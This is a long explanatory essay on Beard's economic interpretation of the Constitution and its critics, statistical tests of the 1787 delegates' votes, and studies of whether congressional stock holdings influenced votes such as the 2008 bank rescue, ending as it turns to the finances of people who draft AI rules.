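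Beard thought he could explain the opponents one at a time. Mason told the Virginia ratifying convention that he was "personally endangered" by the new federal courts. He lived in a district where landholders had once paid rent to Lord Fairfax, and he feared the courts would make them pay it again to Fairfax's heirs. This was a real economic reason to oppose the Constitution, and Mason gave it himself. But he was also a creditor and a speculator in western land, which in Beard's theory were reasons to support it. A historian who already knows how Mason voted can always choose an interest that fits the vote.

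People at the time made the same mistake. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, a supporter of the Constitution, accused Gerry of turning against it because the Convention had rejected his motion to redeem the old continental paper money, of which Gerry supposedly held a great deal. Gerry denied making the motion or holding much of the money. Beard found no trace of the motion in the Convention's records, and he thought Ellsworth was in a poor position to make the charge because Ellsworth held securities himself.

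Someone might argue that a senator supports a licensing bill because she owns shares in a large AI developer. That argument is incomplete in the same way until someone checks what the bill's opponents own.

### What survives the recount

In 1960 Jackson Turner Main, who studied the Constitution's opponents, published a long review disputing how McDonald had gathered and interpreted the evidence on the ratifying conventions. He thought the evidence was more consistent with an economic division than McDonald had allowed. In *The Antifederalists* (1961), Main proposed that the division was between people who depended on commerce and people who did not. On this view, a small farmer who sold his wheat for export had a reason to support the Constitution, whereas Beard would have expected him to oppose it along with other small farmers. If Main was right, economic interests could have divided the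 two sides even if McDonald found no difference between their securities.

McDonald did not deny that economic motives had played a part, and he thought Beard's basic error was to look for one set of rules that would hold in every state. Suppose that security holders favoured the Constitution in one state because they expected Congress to pay them, and opposed it in another because their own state was already paying. The national totals would show no difference between the two sides, although financial interest had decided their position in both states. McDonald's figures are strong evidence against the particular groups Beard proposed, but much weaker evidence that the delegates ignored their property.

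The geographic evidence also survives. Orin Libby had shown in 1894 that the regions most opposed to the Constitution were the ones that had backed paper money and other relief for debtors. His maps do not depend on the Treasury ledgers, so Beard's mistakes about dates do not affect them. But the maps describe districts, and the men who voted against the Constitution in a district full of debtors were not necessarily in debt.

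Woody Holton, a historian of the Revolution, defended Beard in 2002 while conceding most of what the critics had said about the data. In *Lionizing the Beard*, published in Commonplace, he called Beard's figures "highly vulnerable" and his answers about Mason and Gerry unconvincing. Holton argued that the best evidence in the book is what the framers and their contemporaries wrote. He cited a letter in which Hamilton told Washington that the ban on state relief for debtors was one of the Constitution's attractions, and a long passage in which John Marshall described the Constitution's supporters as opposed to such relief and its opponents as in favor of it. Holton suspected that the critics had concentrated on the financial data because the quotations were harder to answer.

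The quotations show that many supporters expected creditors and speculators to benefit, and approved. They are less useful for showing why particular delegates thought so, as Holton acknowledged when he asked how much the framers' own property had influenced them. He found part of the answer in people Beard had left out. Taxpayers in states without a major port had reason to want a federal tariff, because it would reduce the direct taxes on their farms. People who hoped to borrow wanted courts that would enforce debts, since otherwise nobody would lend to them.

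Madison was one of these would-be borrowers. Jefferson had tried to raise a loan for him in Paris and failed, because lenders there knew that Virginia's judges habitually protected debtors. Holton concluded that Madison and others wanted "the right to be sued". Madison therefore had an economic interest in the Constitution that no list of his property would have shown, because it concerned a loan he had been unable to get.

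This is a more believable account of Madison than Beard's, but it is harder to test. If wanting to lend, wanting to borrow and wanting lower taxes all count as reasons to support the Constitution, almost everyone had one. That makes it even more necessary to compare supporters with opponents, which Beard failed to do, and find out whether the opponents wanted to borrow too.

In *Constitutional Convention Delegates Had Common Goal*, Hogeland (2011) makes the fair complaint that people now use Beard's errors to dismiss any mention of conflict over money at the founding. He is less persuasive when he introduces McDonald as a right-wing activist who had chaired Rhode Island's committee to elect Barry Goldwater president. McDonald's politics may explain why he wanted to refute Beard, but they do not show whether he counted the securities correctly. Beard's critics could make the same kind of argument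 about his sympathy for the reformers of 1913.

Commager accepted Beard's account of the delegates' property but thought the theory was weakest when applied to the Constitution itself. It forbids the states to issue paper money or impair contracts, but the framers put no comparable bans on Congress. Gouverneur Morris warned the Convention that "the Monied interest" would oppose the plan if it did not prohibit paper money. The delegates removed the clause that expressly authorised Congress to issue it but did not prohibit it. They also set no barrier to admitting new western states, although several of them distrusted the West. Commager argued that men whose main aim was to protect property from majorities would have protected it better.

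Beard had anticipated the point about Congress. He thought the framers did not need to restrict it explicitly because the Senate, the courts and the indirect election of the president would stop any radical majority. He may have been right, but he counted a ban on the states as evidence of the framers' economic motives and also had an explanation for the missing ban on Congress, so the Constitution's wording could not easily have proved him wrong.

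### Where historians stand now

Very few scholars now accept the thesis as Beard stated it. Graber dates the consensus against his account of the two sides to the late 1960s. Hofstadter wrote in 1968 that Beard's reputation stood "like an imposing ruin" in American historical writing. A year later, Gordon Wood called the idea that property had determined the framers' views too crude to deserve more time. Hofstadter, by contrast, agreed that a man's social and economic position had affected which side he took. But in his Dissent essay he proposed starting again without Beard's categories and treating the framers primarily as nationalists who wanted an effective government without losing their liberties.

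Historians still disagree about how much economic interests mattered. Michael Klarman's *The Framers' Coup* (2016) presents the Constitution as a conservative reaction against popular state governments, an account close in spirit to Beard's that does not rely on his ledger evidence. Others object to separating interests from ideas. Graber summarises an essay in which the historian Jonathan Gienapp argues that people can only recognise and pursue an interest in the terms their political language gives them. On that view, a merchant's account books cannot show what he thought his interest was, so a historian also has to read what he wrote.

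Economists have judged Beard less harshly than most historians have. McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984), in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, described his theory as "much discussed yet unresolved" and tested it with regressions, which can estimate the effect of one kind of property while holding others constant.

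## Statistical tests of the delegates' votes

Forrest McDonald compared the two sides' holdings one kind of property at a time and found little difference. This method can miss a real effect. Suppose owning securities made delegates more supportive of a strong national government and owning slaves made them less supportive. If many security holders were also planters, the two effects would partly cancel, and securities would seem to have had less influence than they did. The ideal test would compare delegates who were alike in everything except their securities.

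No such pairs existed in 1787, so economists estimate the difference from all the delegates at once. McGuire and Ohsfeldt, whose 1984 paper was the first rigorous test of this kind, found voting patterns that broadly matched the divisions Beard had described. They tested only whether the delegates' own interests had affected their votes, which was a narrower claim than Beard's. He had used "class" and "group" interchangeably, and they thought his book was imprecise enough to support several theories.

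### Other things equal

McGuire and Ohsfeldt used logit regression, which estimates the chance of a yes vote from a list of facts about the voter. Their list covered a delegate's property, the interests of the people he represented, and his background, including his rank in the Revolutionary War and his experience in the Continental Congress. The formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …))

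P is the chance that a delegate votes yes, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Each X is a fact about him, such as the number of slaves he owned, or 1 if he held securities and 0 if not. Each b is the weight of the X it multiplies. A computer chooses the weights, and the starting value a, so that the formula gives high chances to the men who voted yes and low chances to those who voted no. A positive weight means the fact made a yes more likely among delegates who were otherwise the same, and a weight of zero means it made no difference.

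If owning slaves had a weight of −1, to use an invented figure, it would lower a delegate's chance of voting yes from 50 per cent to 27 per cent, but would lower a 95 per cent chance only to 87 per cent. Several of the studies conclude that interests mattered "at the margin", which means roughly that property shifted the odds, given everything else about a delegate, but did not settle his vote.

The method works only if the facts on the list don't always occur together. A South Carolina planter usually represented other planters, so his own interests matched theirs. McGuire and Ohsfeldt conceded in *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues at the Constitutional Convention* (1986) that it might be difficult to separate a delegate's interests from those of his constituents. They had warned in 1984 that political philosophy posed the same difficulty. If the men who owned securities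 were the same men who believed in strong government, a regression cannot show which of the two influenced their votes.

Some of the measures were also crude. For each state's wealth, McGuire and Ohsfeldt used estimates from 1774, which covered no county in New Hampshire or Georgia, so they gave those two states their regional averages. For the interests of public creditors, they used each state's balance, whether credit or debt, when the accounts were settled in 1793, which they admitted "leaves much to be desired". They measured the distance from a delegate's home to navigable water in a straight line. Weak measures like these make it harder to detect the influence of constituents, and some of that influence may then be wrongly attributed to the delegate's own property.

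### Working out who voted yes

A regression on the delegates' votes requires a record of how each man voted, which the Convention did not keep. The delegates kept their proceedings secret so that they could speak freely. Each state had one vote, decided by the majority of its delegates present, and a tie counted as "divided". The official journal and Madison's notes give the states' votes but rarely those of individuals.

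Dougherty and Bakker (2014), in *The Power of the Lower South*, explain how the political scientist Keith Dougherty and the economist Jac Heckelman inferred the missing votes, using a process similar to McDonald's:

1. They began with the state's vote. If a state had only two delegates present and voted yes, both must have voted yes. They also counted anyone who proposed or seconded a motion as a yes.
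2. They searched the notes of the debates, and delegates' letters and speeches, for statements about that particular vote.
3. They went back to the state's vote to see whether the positions they now knew settled any of the others.

Maryland's vote on the slave trade shows how delegates' individual votes can be inferred from their state's vote. The motion barred the federal government from interfering with the trade until 1808, and Maryland voted yes. Luther Martin wrote to the state's assembly that he had voted no, which is consistent with what he said in the debate. John Francis Mercer was absent, which left Daniel Carroll, Daniel of St. Thomas Jenifer and James McHenry. If one of them had voted no, the delegation would have split two to two, so all three must have voted yes.

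The arithmetic in this example is sound, but it depends on Martin's word, and he was explaining himself to the people who had sent him. For most votes there is much less evidence. The full collection, *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls at the United States Constitutional Convention* (Dougherty and Heckelman 2016), has 5,121 positions on 620 motions, or about eight delegates per motion. The smaller *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* (Dougherty and Heckelman 2009) has positions for about 25 delegates per motion, or 60 per cent of the 42 who attended on average.

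Part of the difference arises because the smaller collection is based on the assumption that a delegate held the same view on an issue throughout his career, so a speech from another year could count as evidence of his vote in 1787. The larger collection allows for changes of mind and is based only on evidence about the particular vote. Edmund Randolph's change of mind about the Constitution is a reason to prefer this stricter rule, even though it leaves far more gaps.

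The gaps are not random, because a delegate's vote is harder to work out if he came from a large delegation, and harder still if he seldom spoke. Gelman (2012), in a master's thesis on how much the delegates talked, raised the possibility that those with more extreme views spoke more because they had more persuading to do. If so, the record overstates how divided the Convention was.

Thirteen of the 55 delegates have ten or fewer known positions in the data that Dougherty and Bakker used. They include Robert Morris, the Philadelphia merchant who had run Congress's finances during the war; George Clymer, whom Beard counted among the larger security holders; and James McClurg, who according to Beard had bought certificates to speculate. Their votes are among the most important for testing Beard's theory. Dougherty and Bakker used statistical guesses to place eleven of the thirteen on their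 map of the delegates, based on their states' votes and on facts such as whether a man was a merchant or had worked in banking. That is reasonable for a map, but nobody could use the guesses to test whether merchants and bankers voted alike, because the guesses are partly based on those occupations.

### What the regressions found

McGuire and Ohsfeldt's 1986 paper moved from the general pattern of voting to particular issues, including the struggle between North and South over export duties, slavery and navigation acts, which would have let Congress favour American ships over foreign ones. The historian Merrill Jensen called this struggle the bitterest fight of the Convention. The paper's strongest result was that delegates who owned slaves, or who represented people who did, were more likely to oppose proposals that favoured a national form of government.

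McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that, with other interests held constant, delegates who owned slaves were less likely to support the Constitution. Several historians had concluded that slaveholding interests were on the national side. Both findings can be true, because many slaveowners were rich men who also held securities and had reasons to want a government that could pay its debts. A simple count would attribute to slaveholding the support that came from owning securities. McGuire and Ohsfeldt suggested that Beard had overrated the planters' fear of slave revolts. The votes could have contradicted their account of the planters, but not Beard's.

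McGuire extended the work in a book, *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003), which the economist Russell Sobel reviewed for the Independent Institute. The framers' votes were correlated with the debt they held, the slaves they owned, and how commercial their home districts were. McGuire maintained that these interests affected votes at the margin and that other factors, including political philosophy, also influenced the delegates. The book lists the predicted probability of a yes beside each delegate's vote, which is good practice because a logit model can fit the Convention as a whole and still be wrong about many delegates.

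All this work relied on the same sixteen votes, from a miscellaneous list that McDonald had drawn up in the 1950s. In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, Heckelman and Dougherty (2007) tested how much the results depended on the way earlier researchers had assembled the data. They dropped delegates who were absent, worked out the votes again from the original sources, and tried different subsets of the sixteen. They also rebuilt the measures of constituents' interests to account for districts within a state, since a state average is a poor measure of interests in an untypical district.

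After these changes, the delegates' own interests still mattered, but their constituents' interests mattered less than earlier work had claimed. This fits Beard's argument better than the reverse would, because he wrote about what the framers themselves owned. One objection is that a delegate's own property is easier to measure than his constituents' interests. It is also unclear who the constituents were, because the states appointed the delegates instead of having districts elect them.

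Another shortcoming of McDonald's list is that, by Dougherty and Heckelman's classification, only one of its sixteen votes concerned public debt or currency, the issues that Beard thought mattered most to owners of personalty. In *Personalty interests at the Constitutional Convention* (2010), Heckelman and Dougherty inferred votes on those issues and tested two versions of his theory. They found little evidence for the narrow version, in which all owners of personalty voted together and supported the Constitution, and some evidence for a looser version, in which personalty and realty each affected votes at the margin.

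Beard's category of personalty included men with opposite interests in the clause banning state paper money, so the failure of the narrow version is not surprising. A man who had lent money wanted the ban, while a man who had borrowed to buy western land might have been glad to repay his debt in paper money.

### The missing effect of public securities

Heckelman and Dougherty (2013), in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, used their new data on more than 600 votes to place each delegate on a single scale based on his whole voting record. The scale ran roughly from defenders of the states to supporters of a strong national government. They then tried to explain the delegates' positions by their property, careers and constituents.

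*Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (Blackman, 2011) quoted the results from a draft of the paper. Owning slaves and owning private securities, such as bank stock, each helped to explain a delegate's position. So did years of service as a legislator, judge or executive official, and how fully the delegate's state had paid what the old Congress asked of it. Neither owning public securities nor the population of the delegate's state had a significant effect.

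If the owners of public securities had been the driving force behind the whole Constitution, as Beard thought, their votes ought to have placed them towards the national end of the scale. But the test is less informative about the clauses on the debt, because a position based on hundreds of votes mostly reflects how a delegate voted on other matters, such as the Senate, the presidency and the courts. A security holder who sided with the creditors on three or four motions and otherwise voted like his neighbours would have nearly the same position on the scale as they did.

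One of the controls also makes the result harder to interpret. The draft controls for whether a delegate was an Anti-Federalist, an opponent of the Constitution, which is close to the outcome being explained. If some men became Anti-Federalists because of what they owned, this control removes part of the effect of their property. The estimated effects of slaves and private securities remained even with the control, which counts in their favour. The control may partly explain why public securities showed no effect.

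An undergraduate thesis by Highkin (2019), *Delegate Voting at the 1787 Constitutional Convention*, examined what made a delegate vote against the majority of his own state's delegation. This approach removes the effect of whatever a state's delegates had in common, which helps separate personal interests from local ones when the two overlap. Highkin also divided the Convention at the Great Compromise of July 1787, which gave the states equal votes in the Senate and seats by population in the House. Public securities, slaves and distance from navigable water all affected how likely a delegate was to break with his delegation, but their effects differed before and after the Compromise. Once the delegates knew who would control Congress, they could better judge how a power given to Congress would affect their property.

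The encyclopedia chapter *US Constitutional Convention* (Dougherty and Rossier, 2025) summarises this work as showing that individual and constituent interests influenced votes on the margin, but that Beard's two economic factions did not exist. Newer studies emphasise coalitions that shifted depending on whether the issue was federalism, representation or slavery. Dougherty wrote or co-wrote much of the underlying research, so this is the view of the people who built the data rather than an independent assessment.

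### Specific clauses and general design

One of the findings Sobel singled out in McGuire's book is that personal interests influenced the Constitution's specific content more than its overall design.

Export taxes are a good example of specific content. Exports per head from the southern states were roughly twice those from the northern ones, and South Carolina and Georgia depended largely on exporting rice and indigo. A rice planter could have estimated how much a tax on exports would cost him. It is much harder to say what he stood to gain from a legislature of two chambers, or from a single president rather than a committee of three, because that depended on who would hold those offices and what they would do for decades to come.

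Before most of the regressions were published, the political scientists Jillson and Eubanks (1984) had proposed a similar division in *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*. They distinguished "higher" questions about what sort of government to have from "lower" ones about particular rules, such as who could vote and how many seats each state would get. They argued that principles decided the higher questions and interests the lower ones. On this account, historians who emphasized ideas had been studying different parts of the Convention from those who emphasized interests.

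Jillson and Eubanks sorted the states into groups that tended to vote together. Over the first two weeks of debate, from 29 May to 9 June, two groups accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the votes. Jillson and Eubanks took one group to be believers in a large national republic and the other to be believers in small republics. These labels are their interpretation, and they fit New York badly. Its votes went strongly with the large-republic group, yet Dougherty and Bakker place two of its three delegates, John Lansing and Robert Yates, among the firmest defenders of the states. The large-republic group also came mostly from the middle of the country and the other group from its two ends. Regions differ in their economies as well as their ideas, and state votes cannot show which mattered more or what property any delegate owned.

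Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, had better data for the first two months, combining all the state votes with the individual votes they could recover. They sorted the debates into three dimensions: representation, the design of national institutions, and federalism (the division of power between the nation and the states). They found that economic interests strongly influenced the voting, but that "specific interests only mattered on specific dimensions". Interests therefore had some part in the general design. A researcher has to match a kind of property to a question on which it could matter, which is easiest when the effect on the property's value is direct and the owner could foresee it.

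Even votes on something as concrete as the number of seats could depend on a forecast. Georgia had few people in 1787, but its delegates voted with the large states because they expected it to grow. A researcher who looked only at the census would have put Georgia on the wrong side.

The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people would choose just rules if they did not know what place they would have in society. Sobel took McGuire's results to show that no real constitution-makers are in that position. That conclusion is fair for the votes on export taxes and slavery. The delegates were closer to Rawls's position when they voted on the general design of the government, because they could not foresee how it would affect them. As one would expect, their economic interests had weaker effects on those votes. In an AI bill, a shield against liability resembles the export tax, since a company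 can estimate what it is worth. A new federal regulator is more like the design of the Senate, because its effects on a company are harder to predict.

### Few men, many regressions

McGuire and Ohsfeldt could use at most 53 delegates for any vote. A regression can separate the effect of owning securities from that of owning slaves only if some delegates owned one and not the other. Separating both effects from that of region requires such delegates in both the North and the South. After a few such divisions, an estimate may depend on three or four delegates, and a mistake about one man's vote or property can change it.

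Beard noted that no small farmer sat in the Convention, and the historian Clinton Rossiter thought a dozen farmers from the backcountry would have been enough to prevent a nationalist constitution. Regressions on the delegates' votes can't test that, because they compare rich planters with rich merchants and lawyers. If the most important economic division of 1787 was between the delegates and people outside the Convention, no analysis of their votes will detect it.

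Running many regressions also makes it likely that some results will be significant by chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who tests ten kinds of interest on each of sixteen votes has 160 results, and should expect about eight to be significant even if property had no influence. McGuire and Ohsfeldt tried more than twenty combinations of variables for each issue, and reported that the direction of the significant effects generally stayed the same, except on the last three issues. This suggests that the choice of variables made little difference on most issues, but the effects could still be due to chance, because every combination used the same few dozen men.

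McGuire and Ohsfeldt ran their tests both with and without assumed votes for absent delegates, and the results were similar.

### Bargains across votes

Nobody has found a good way to account for vote trading. Historians have long suspected that South Carolina's delegates agreed to give up their demand that navigation acts need a two-thirds majority in Congress, in return for Connecticut's help in protecting the slave trade. If they made that bargain, each side voted against its own interest on one question to get its way on another. In a regression that takes the votes one at a time, New Englanders would appear to support the slave trade and southern planters to help northern shipowners. Interests would then seem to have had little influence, even though they would have been strong enough to bring about the deal.

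McGuire and Ohsfeldt knew that vote trading was a problem but had no solution to it. They pointed out that of three recent economics papers on how legislators vote on single issues, two ignored vote trading and the third mentioned it without offering a solution.

Dougherty and Bakker doubt that such concessions explain most of what South Carolina and Georgia achieved. The two states were on the winning side of about 75 per cent of votes, almost exactly the same as the average northern state, and 35 per cent of their own motions passed, compared with 41 per cent for the North. Dougherty and Bakker argue that the two states tended to win when a proposal combined southern interests with states' rights, which attracted delegates from elsewhere who wanted to limit the national government. They usually lost when a vote simply set North against South. On this view, the ban on export taxes needed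 no bargain, because delegates who didn't share the planters' obvious interest in it had their own reasons to vote for it.

The Convention's voting rule could also have kept the text from reflecting the delegates' positions. Each state had one vote, so a proposal that most delegates supported could still lose if those delegates came from too few states. The rule seems to have made little difference. Carlsen and Heckelman (2016) estimated how 398 votes would have gone if each delegate had voted separately, and only 16 of the outcomes changed.

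The state ratifying conventions avoid some of these difficulties. They had many more delegates, who voted individually on a finished text, and McGuire and Ohsfeldt thought tactical voting was less likely there. In his own summary of his findings, reproduced in the blog post *Economic Interests and the Drafting of the US Constitution* (2011), McGuire concludes that economic interests played an important role in ratification too. But delegates had to accept or reject the whole Constitution. If a slaveowner welcomed the ban on export taxes but feared northern control of shipping, a regression on his vote cannot show which clause decided it.

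## Tests on modern lawmakers whose holdings are disclosed

Beard had to guess when many delegates acquired their securities, and the economists who tested his theory had to infer how most delegates voted. Researchers who study the modern US Congress have records of both. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires members to list their investments every year, and the House publishes each member's votes.

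A lawmaker who thinks well of banks may buy bank shares and also vote for laws that banks want, without the shares influencing the vote. Ideally, researchers would assign shares to lawmakers at random. Because they can't, they use holdings from before an issue arose, compare members who are otherwise alike, or follow the same member over time.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy bad mortgage assets from financial companies. The House rejected a rescue bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. On 3 October the House passed an amended version, worth $700 billion, by 263 to 171.

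Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, tested whether members who owned shares in banks and life insurers were more likely to support the rescue. At the start of 2008, 126 of the 434 members owned such shares. In the first vote, 58 per cent of these investors voted yes, compared with 43 per cent of the others. They then ran logit regressions, as economists had done for the delegates of 1787, to control for each member's party, ideology, campaign donations and district. With these controls, the predicted chance of a yes in the first vote was 67 per cent for investors and 41 per cent for the others. In the second vote, it was 73 per cent for investors and 54 per cent for the others. They consider the first vote the better test because party leaders put more pressure on members before the second.

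Adding controls widened the gap from 15 points to 26, although controls usually shrink a gap like this. The increase is probably due to how the model accounts for other shares. Almost 80 per cent of the investors also owned shares in large companies outside finance, compared with 24 per cent of the other members, and in the model of the first vote, owning those shares made a yes vote less likely. This fits poorly with the theory, because the crash threatened those shares too, and a member who wanted to protect a portfolio should have had another reason to vote for the rescue.

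Tahoun and van Lent also matched investors with non-investors who had received similar donations from financial companies and whose voters were about equally opposed to the rescue. Investors were 12 points more likely to vote yes when the matched members also had to belong to the same party, and 13 points more likely when they had to have similar ideologies instead. These figures are safer to rely on than the 26 points because they are close to the raw gap and don't depend on the odd result for other shares.

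### Members who already favoured banks

The holdings date from almost nine months before the Treasury proposed the rescue, so no member can have bought them with the vote in mind. But a member could have bought them out of a general faith in banks. Tahoun and van Lent tried to check for this in three ways.

They first looked at 56 members who had owned shares in financial firms at some point between 2004 and 2007 but had none by January 2008. If faith in banks explained the votes, these former owners should have voted much like the current ones, but they were not significantly more likely to vote yes than members who had never invested. The estimate is imprecise because the group is so small, though, and someone who sold bank shares in 2007, as mortgage losses mounted, may have done so because they had lost that faith.

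The second check used seven votes from 2007 on other subjects, including a trade agreement. Members who owned financial shares showed no consistent difference from other members in these votes. This counts against a general sympathy for business as the explanation, but it does not rule out a belief about banks in particular, which would have affected only votes about banks.

The third check comes closest to a random assignment of wealth. Some members' spouses had pension plans whose returns depended on the markets and not on the member's opinions. Members whose spouse's plan lost money in 2008 were about 23 per cent more likely to vote for the rescue. However, only 84 members had a spouse with such a plan, and the returns covered all of 2008, including the three months after the vote.

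Members who watched their own bank shares fall may also have understood sooner how serious the crisis was. Tahoun and van Lent concede that they cannot separate personal interest from better information or stronger beliefs.

### Smaller effects on other votes

In *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, Peterson and Grose (2020) built their own record of what House members owned because they had found many errors in data from the Center for Responsive Politics. The Center, a nonprofit that compiles the disclosure forms, was Tahoun and van Lent's main source. Peterson, Grose and four assistants read the forms, many of them handwritten, and catalogued more than 100,000 assets.

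They examined five votes. For each, they identified companies with a direct stake in the bill and calculated what proportion of each member's stock portfolio was in those companies. They then compared members who owned no shares in them with members whose proportion was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average.

A 1999 law allowed banks and insurers to merge. Citicorp and Travelers had already merged under a temporary waiver, and their shares would probably have fallen if the bill had failed. Members with larger stakes in them were 1.1 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Members with larger stakes in troubled financial companies were 5 points more likely to support the bank rescue in each of its two votes, and those with larger stakes in General Motors and Ford were 8 points more likely to vote to rescue the car makers in December 2008. Owning shares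 in the biggest banks had no significant effect on a 2000 vote to deregulate financial derivatives, but that measure was part of a large spending bill, so members were also voting on much else.

The statistical evidence for most of these effects is weak. The significance levels that Peterson and Grose report match those of one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Only the result for the car makers would be significant at the 5 per cent level on the more usual two-sided test.

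To account for prior sympathy, they controlled for party, ideology, total wealth, donations and the member's district. They also found almost no relationship between members' holdings in these companies and their party or ideology, so the results are unlikely to arise simply because conservatives bought more bank shares and voted as conservatives do. They still describe their results as associations, because members chose their own investments.

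The study's list of troubled financial companies includes Lehman Brothers, which had gone bankrupt two weeks before the first vote. Lawmakers who held its shares had almost nothing left to save. If they supported the rescue anyway, the lessons of their loss explain their votes better than the hope of gain does. Beard's two theories of motive differ on this point, and a measure that combines Lehman with companies that were still trading does not separate them.

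### What shareholders learn

Amiram, Chircop and Kröchert, in *Do Financial Investment Decisions Affect Individuals’ Non-Financial Decisions?*, set out to study learning separately from financial interest. They followed members of Congress who first bought shares in listed companies between 2004 and 2014, and compared how often each voted against the party leader before and after. Their comparison group was members who started investing in other years or never did. They counted only votes on how government agencies are run, which were unlikely to affect the value of anyone's shares.

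Lawmakers broke with their party more often after they started investing. One of them was Brad Miller, a Democrat from North Carolina who bought shares in Cisco, PepsiCo and General Electric in 2007. He had not broken with his party on such votes in the earlier years of the data, but he did so repeatedly afterwards, including on a 2008 bill requiring some agencies to choose their inspectors general for ability and without regard to party. Amiram and colleagues suggest that he had learned from the way companies choose their auditors, though they admit that the example is anecdotal.

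Following the same person over time removes the influence of anything about them that stays fixed, such as a long-held ideology, but not the influence of a change of mind, which could lead a member both to buy shares and to start disagreeing with the party. Another of their tests is stronger on this point. Members who owned shares in companies hit by hurricanes, floods or other natural disasters broke with their party more often on housing votes, and they could hardly have chosen the shares because of the disasters.

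If these results are right, owning shares can change how people vote even when they have nothing to gain. A difference in voting between owners and non-owners would then not be enough to show a financial motive.

### Voters, donors and ideology

Lawmakers also answer to voters and campaign donors. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009) compares the influence of both groups with that of ideology in the votes on the bank rescue and on a July 2008 law to help homeowners behind on their mortgages. It does not measure what the lawmakers owned.

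All but three Democrats voted for the housing law, so the analysis covers the Republicans, of whom 45 voted for it and 149 against. A Republican was 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes if the mortgage default rate in their district was one standard deviation higher, and 16.3 points less likely if their past votes were one standard deviation more conservative. Default rates were unrelated to how conservative the district's Republican was, so ideology is unlikely to explain the effect of defaults. That effect came from the rise in defaults between 2005 and 2007 rather than the level in 2005, which also makes lasting differences between districts a less likely explanation.

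Donations raise the same difficulty as shares, since donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Mian and colleagues found that members of Congress who received one standard deviation more in donations from the financial industry were 6 percentage points more likely to vote for the bank rescue. But among 24 members who were about to retire and no longer needed campaign money, past donations had no relation to votes. If the industry had merely given to politicians who already agreed with it, the retiring members who had received more should also have been more likely to vote for the rescue. The small sample limits this evidence.

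Ideology also limited how much donations mattered. The same increase in donations raised the chance of a yes vote by 12 percentage points among members one standard deviation more liberal than average, but made almost no difference among members one standard deviation more conservative. The estimate became less stable when Mian and colleagues added more controls.

### Holdings beside party and ideology

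The table compares the estimates from studies of the 2008 votes with the simple difference between the parties. The figures are not exactly comparable, because some are differences between owners and non-owners and others are for a change of one standard deviation.

| Vote in the House, 2008 | What differs between members | Difference in the chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, first vote | Owning financial shares, same party | 12 points |
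| Bank rescue, first vote | Owning financial shares, similar ideology | 13 points |
| Bank rescue, each vote | Larger stake in troubled financial companies | 5 points |
| Bank rescue, second vote | More donations from the financial industry | 6 points |
| Bank rescue, first vote | Party, with no controls | About 26 points |
| Car makers' rescue | Larger stake in General Motors or Ford | 8 points |
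| Car makers' rescue | Party, with no controls | More than 70 points |
| Housing law, Republicans only | More mortgage defaults in the district | 13 points |
| Housing law, Republicans only | More conservative ideology | 16 points, towards no |

On the first bank vote, personal holdings made perhaps half as much difference as party. In Tahoun and van Lent's main regression, owning financial shares had about the same weight as being a Republican, but in the opposite direction, and ideology had almost none. But party and ideology overlap so much that a regression cannot reliably separate their influence.

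The bank rescue was also an unusual vote because it split both parties. Peterson and Grose left out the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crisis, because members voted on it largely along party lines. When nearly all members vote with their party, differences in their holdings can explain very little about how they vote. The estimates of 5 to 13 points therefore apply to votes on which leaders let members decide for themselves, and would probably be smaller for a typical vote. Peterson and Grose also cite a 1983 study of farm bills by Susan Welch and John Peters, which found that members' agricultural investments had no direct effect on their votes.

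Even a real effect on votes need not change the result. Suppose owning financial shares made each of the 126 investors about 12 percentage points more likely to support the rescue in the first vote. Without the shares, the bill would have received about 15 fewer yes votes, but it failed anyway. In the second vote, the matched estimate is about 10 points, or some 13 votes, and the bill passed by 92.

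### Votes on AI

Recent research on the investments of members of Congress is mostly about how well they trade. *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes members who beat similar colleagues by nearly 50 percentage points a year after becoming congressional leaders. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) found that members' portfolios on average matched the market or did worse. These studies help show whether office makes members better investors, not whether their investments affect their votes. No study seems to have linked members' technology shares to their votes on AI bills yet.

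*Lawmakers invest in tech, AI, and crypto* (Werschkul 2026) reported that members directly owned more than $270 million of leading technology stocks, including about $43 million of the chip maker Nvidia. Members of both parties own Nvidia shares, which would help a researcher separate the effect of owning them from the effect of party. But many members also own technology companies through funds that track the whole market, so it may be hard to find a comparison group with no stake.

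Lawmakers' holdings are most likely to affect a vote like the one on the car makers, where the outcome has an obvious effect on the share prices of a few identifiable companies. A vote on whether Nvidia may sell its chips in a particular country would meet these conditions, but a vote on creating an AI regulator would not, because its effect on companies is harder to predict.

Disclosure makes such a test possible, but the forms are imprecise. Members report asset values only in ranges, and Tahoun and van Lent could not tell whether many of the trades made in 2008 came before or after the votes. Members must now report trades above $1,000 within 45 days, though still not in exact amounts, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. In July 2026 the House passed a bill that would stop members from buying individual stocks but let them keep those they already own, according to Fortune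 (2026). Ethics groups objected that this would preserve existing conflicts of interest. The ban on purchases would also help researchers, because members could no longer buy shares with a coming bill in mind.

Most people who draft AI rules never cast a recorded vote. A committee aide, a White House adviser or an expert working on the European code of practice may have more influence over a clause than the legislators who later approve it. To test whether their holdings affected their positions, a researcher would need their comments, memos or proposed amendments. Even for legislators, a vote on final passage comes after most of the drafting, so it records whether a member accepted the text but not who chose the words.

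## What is on record about the finances of people who draft AI rules

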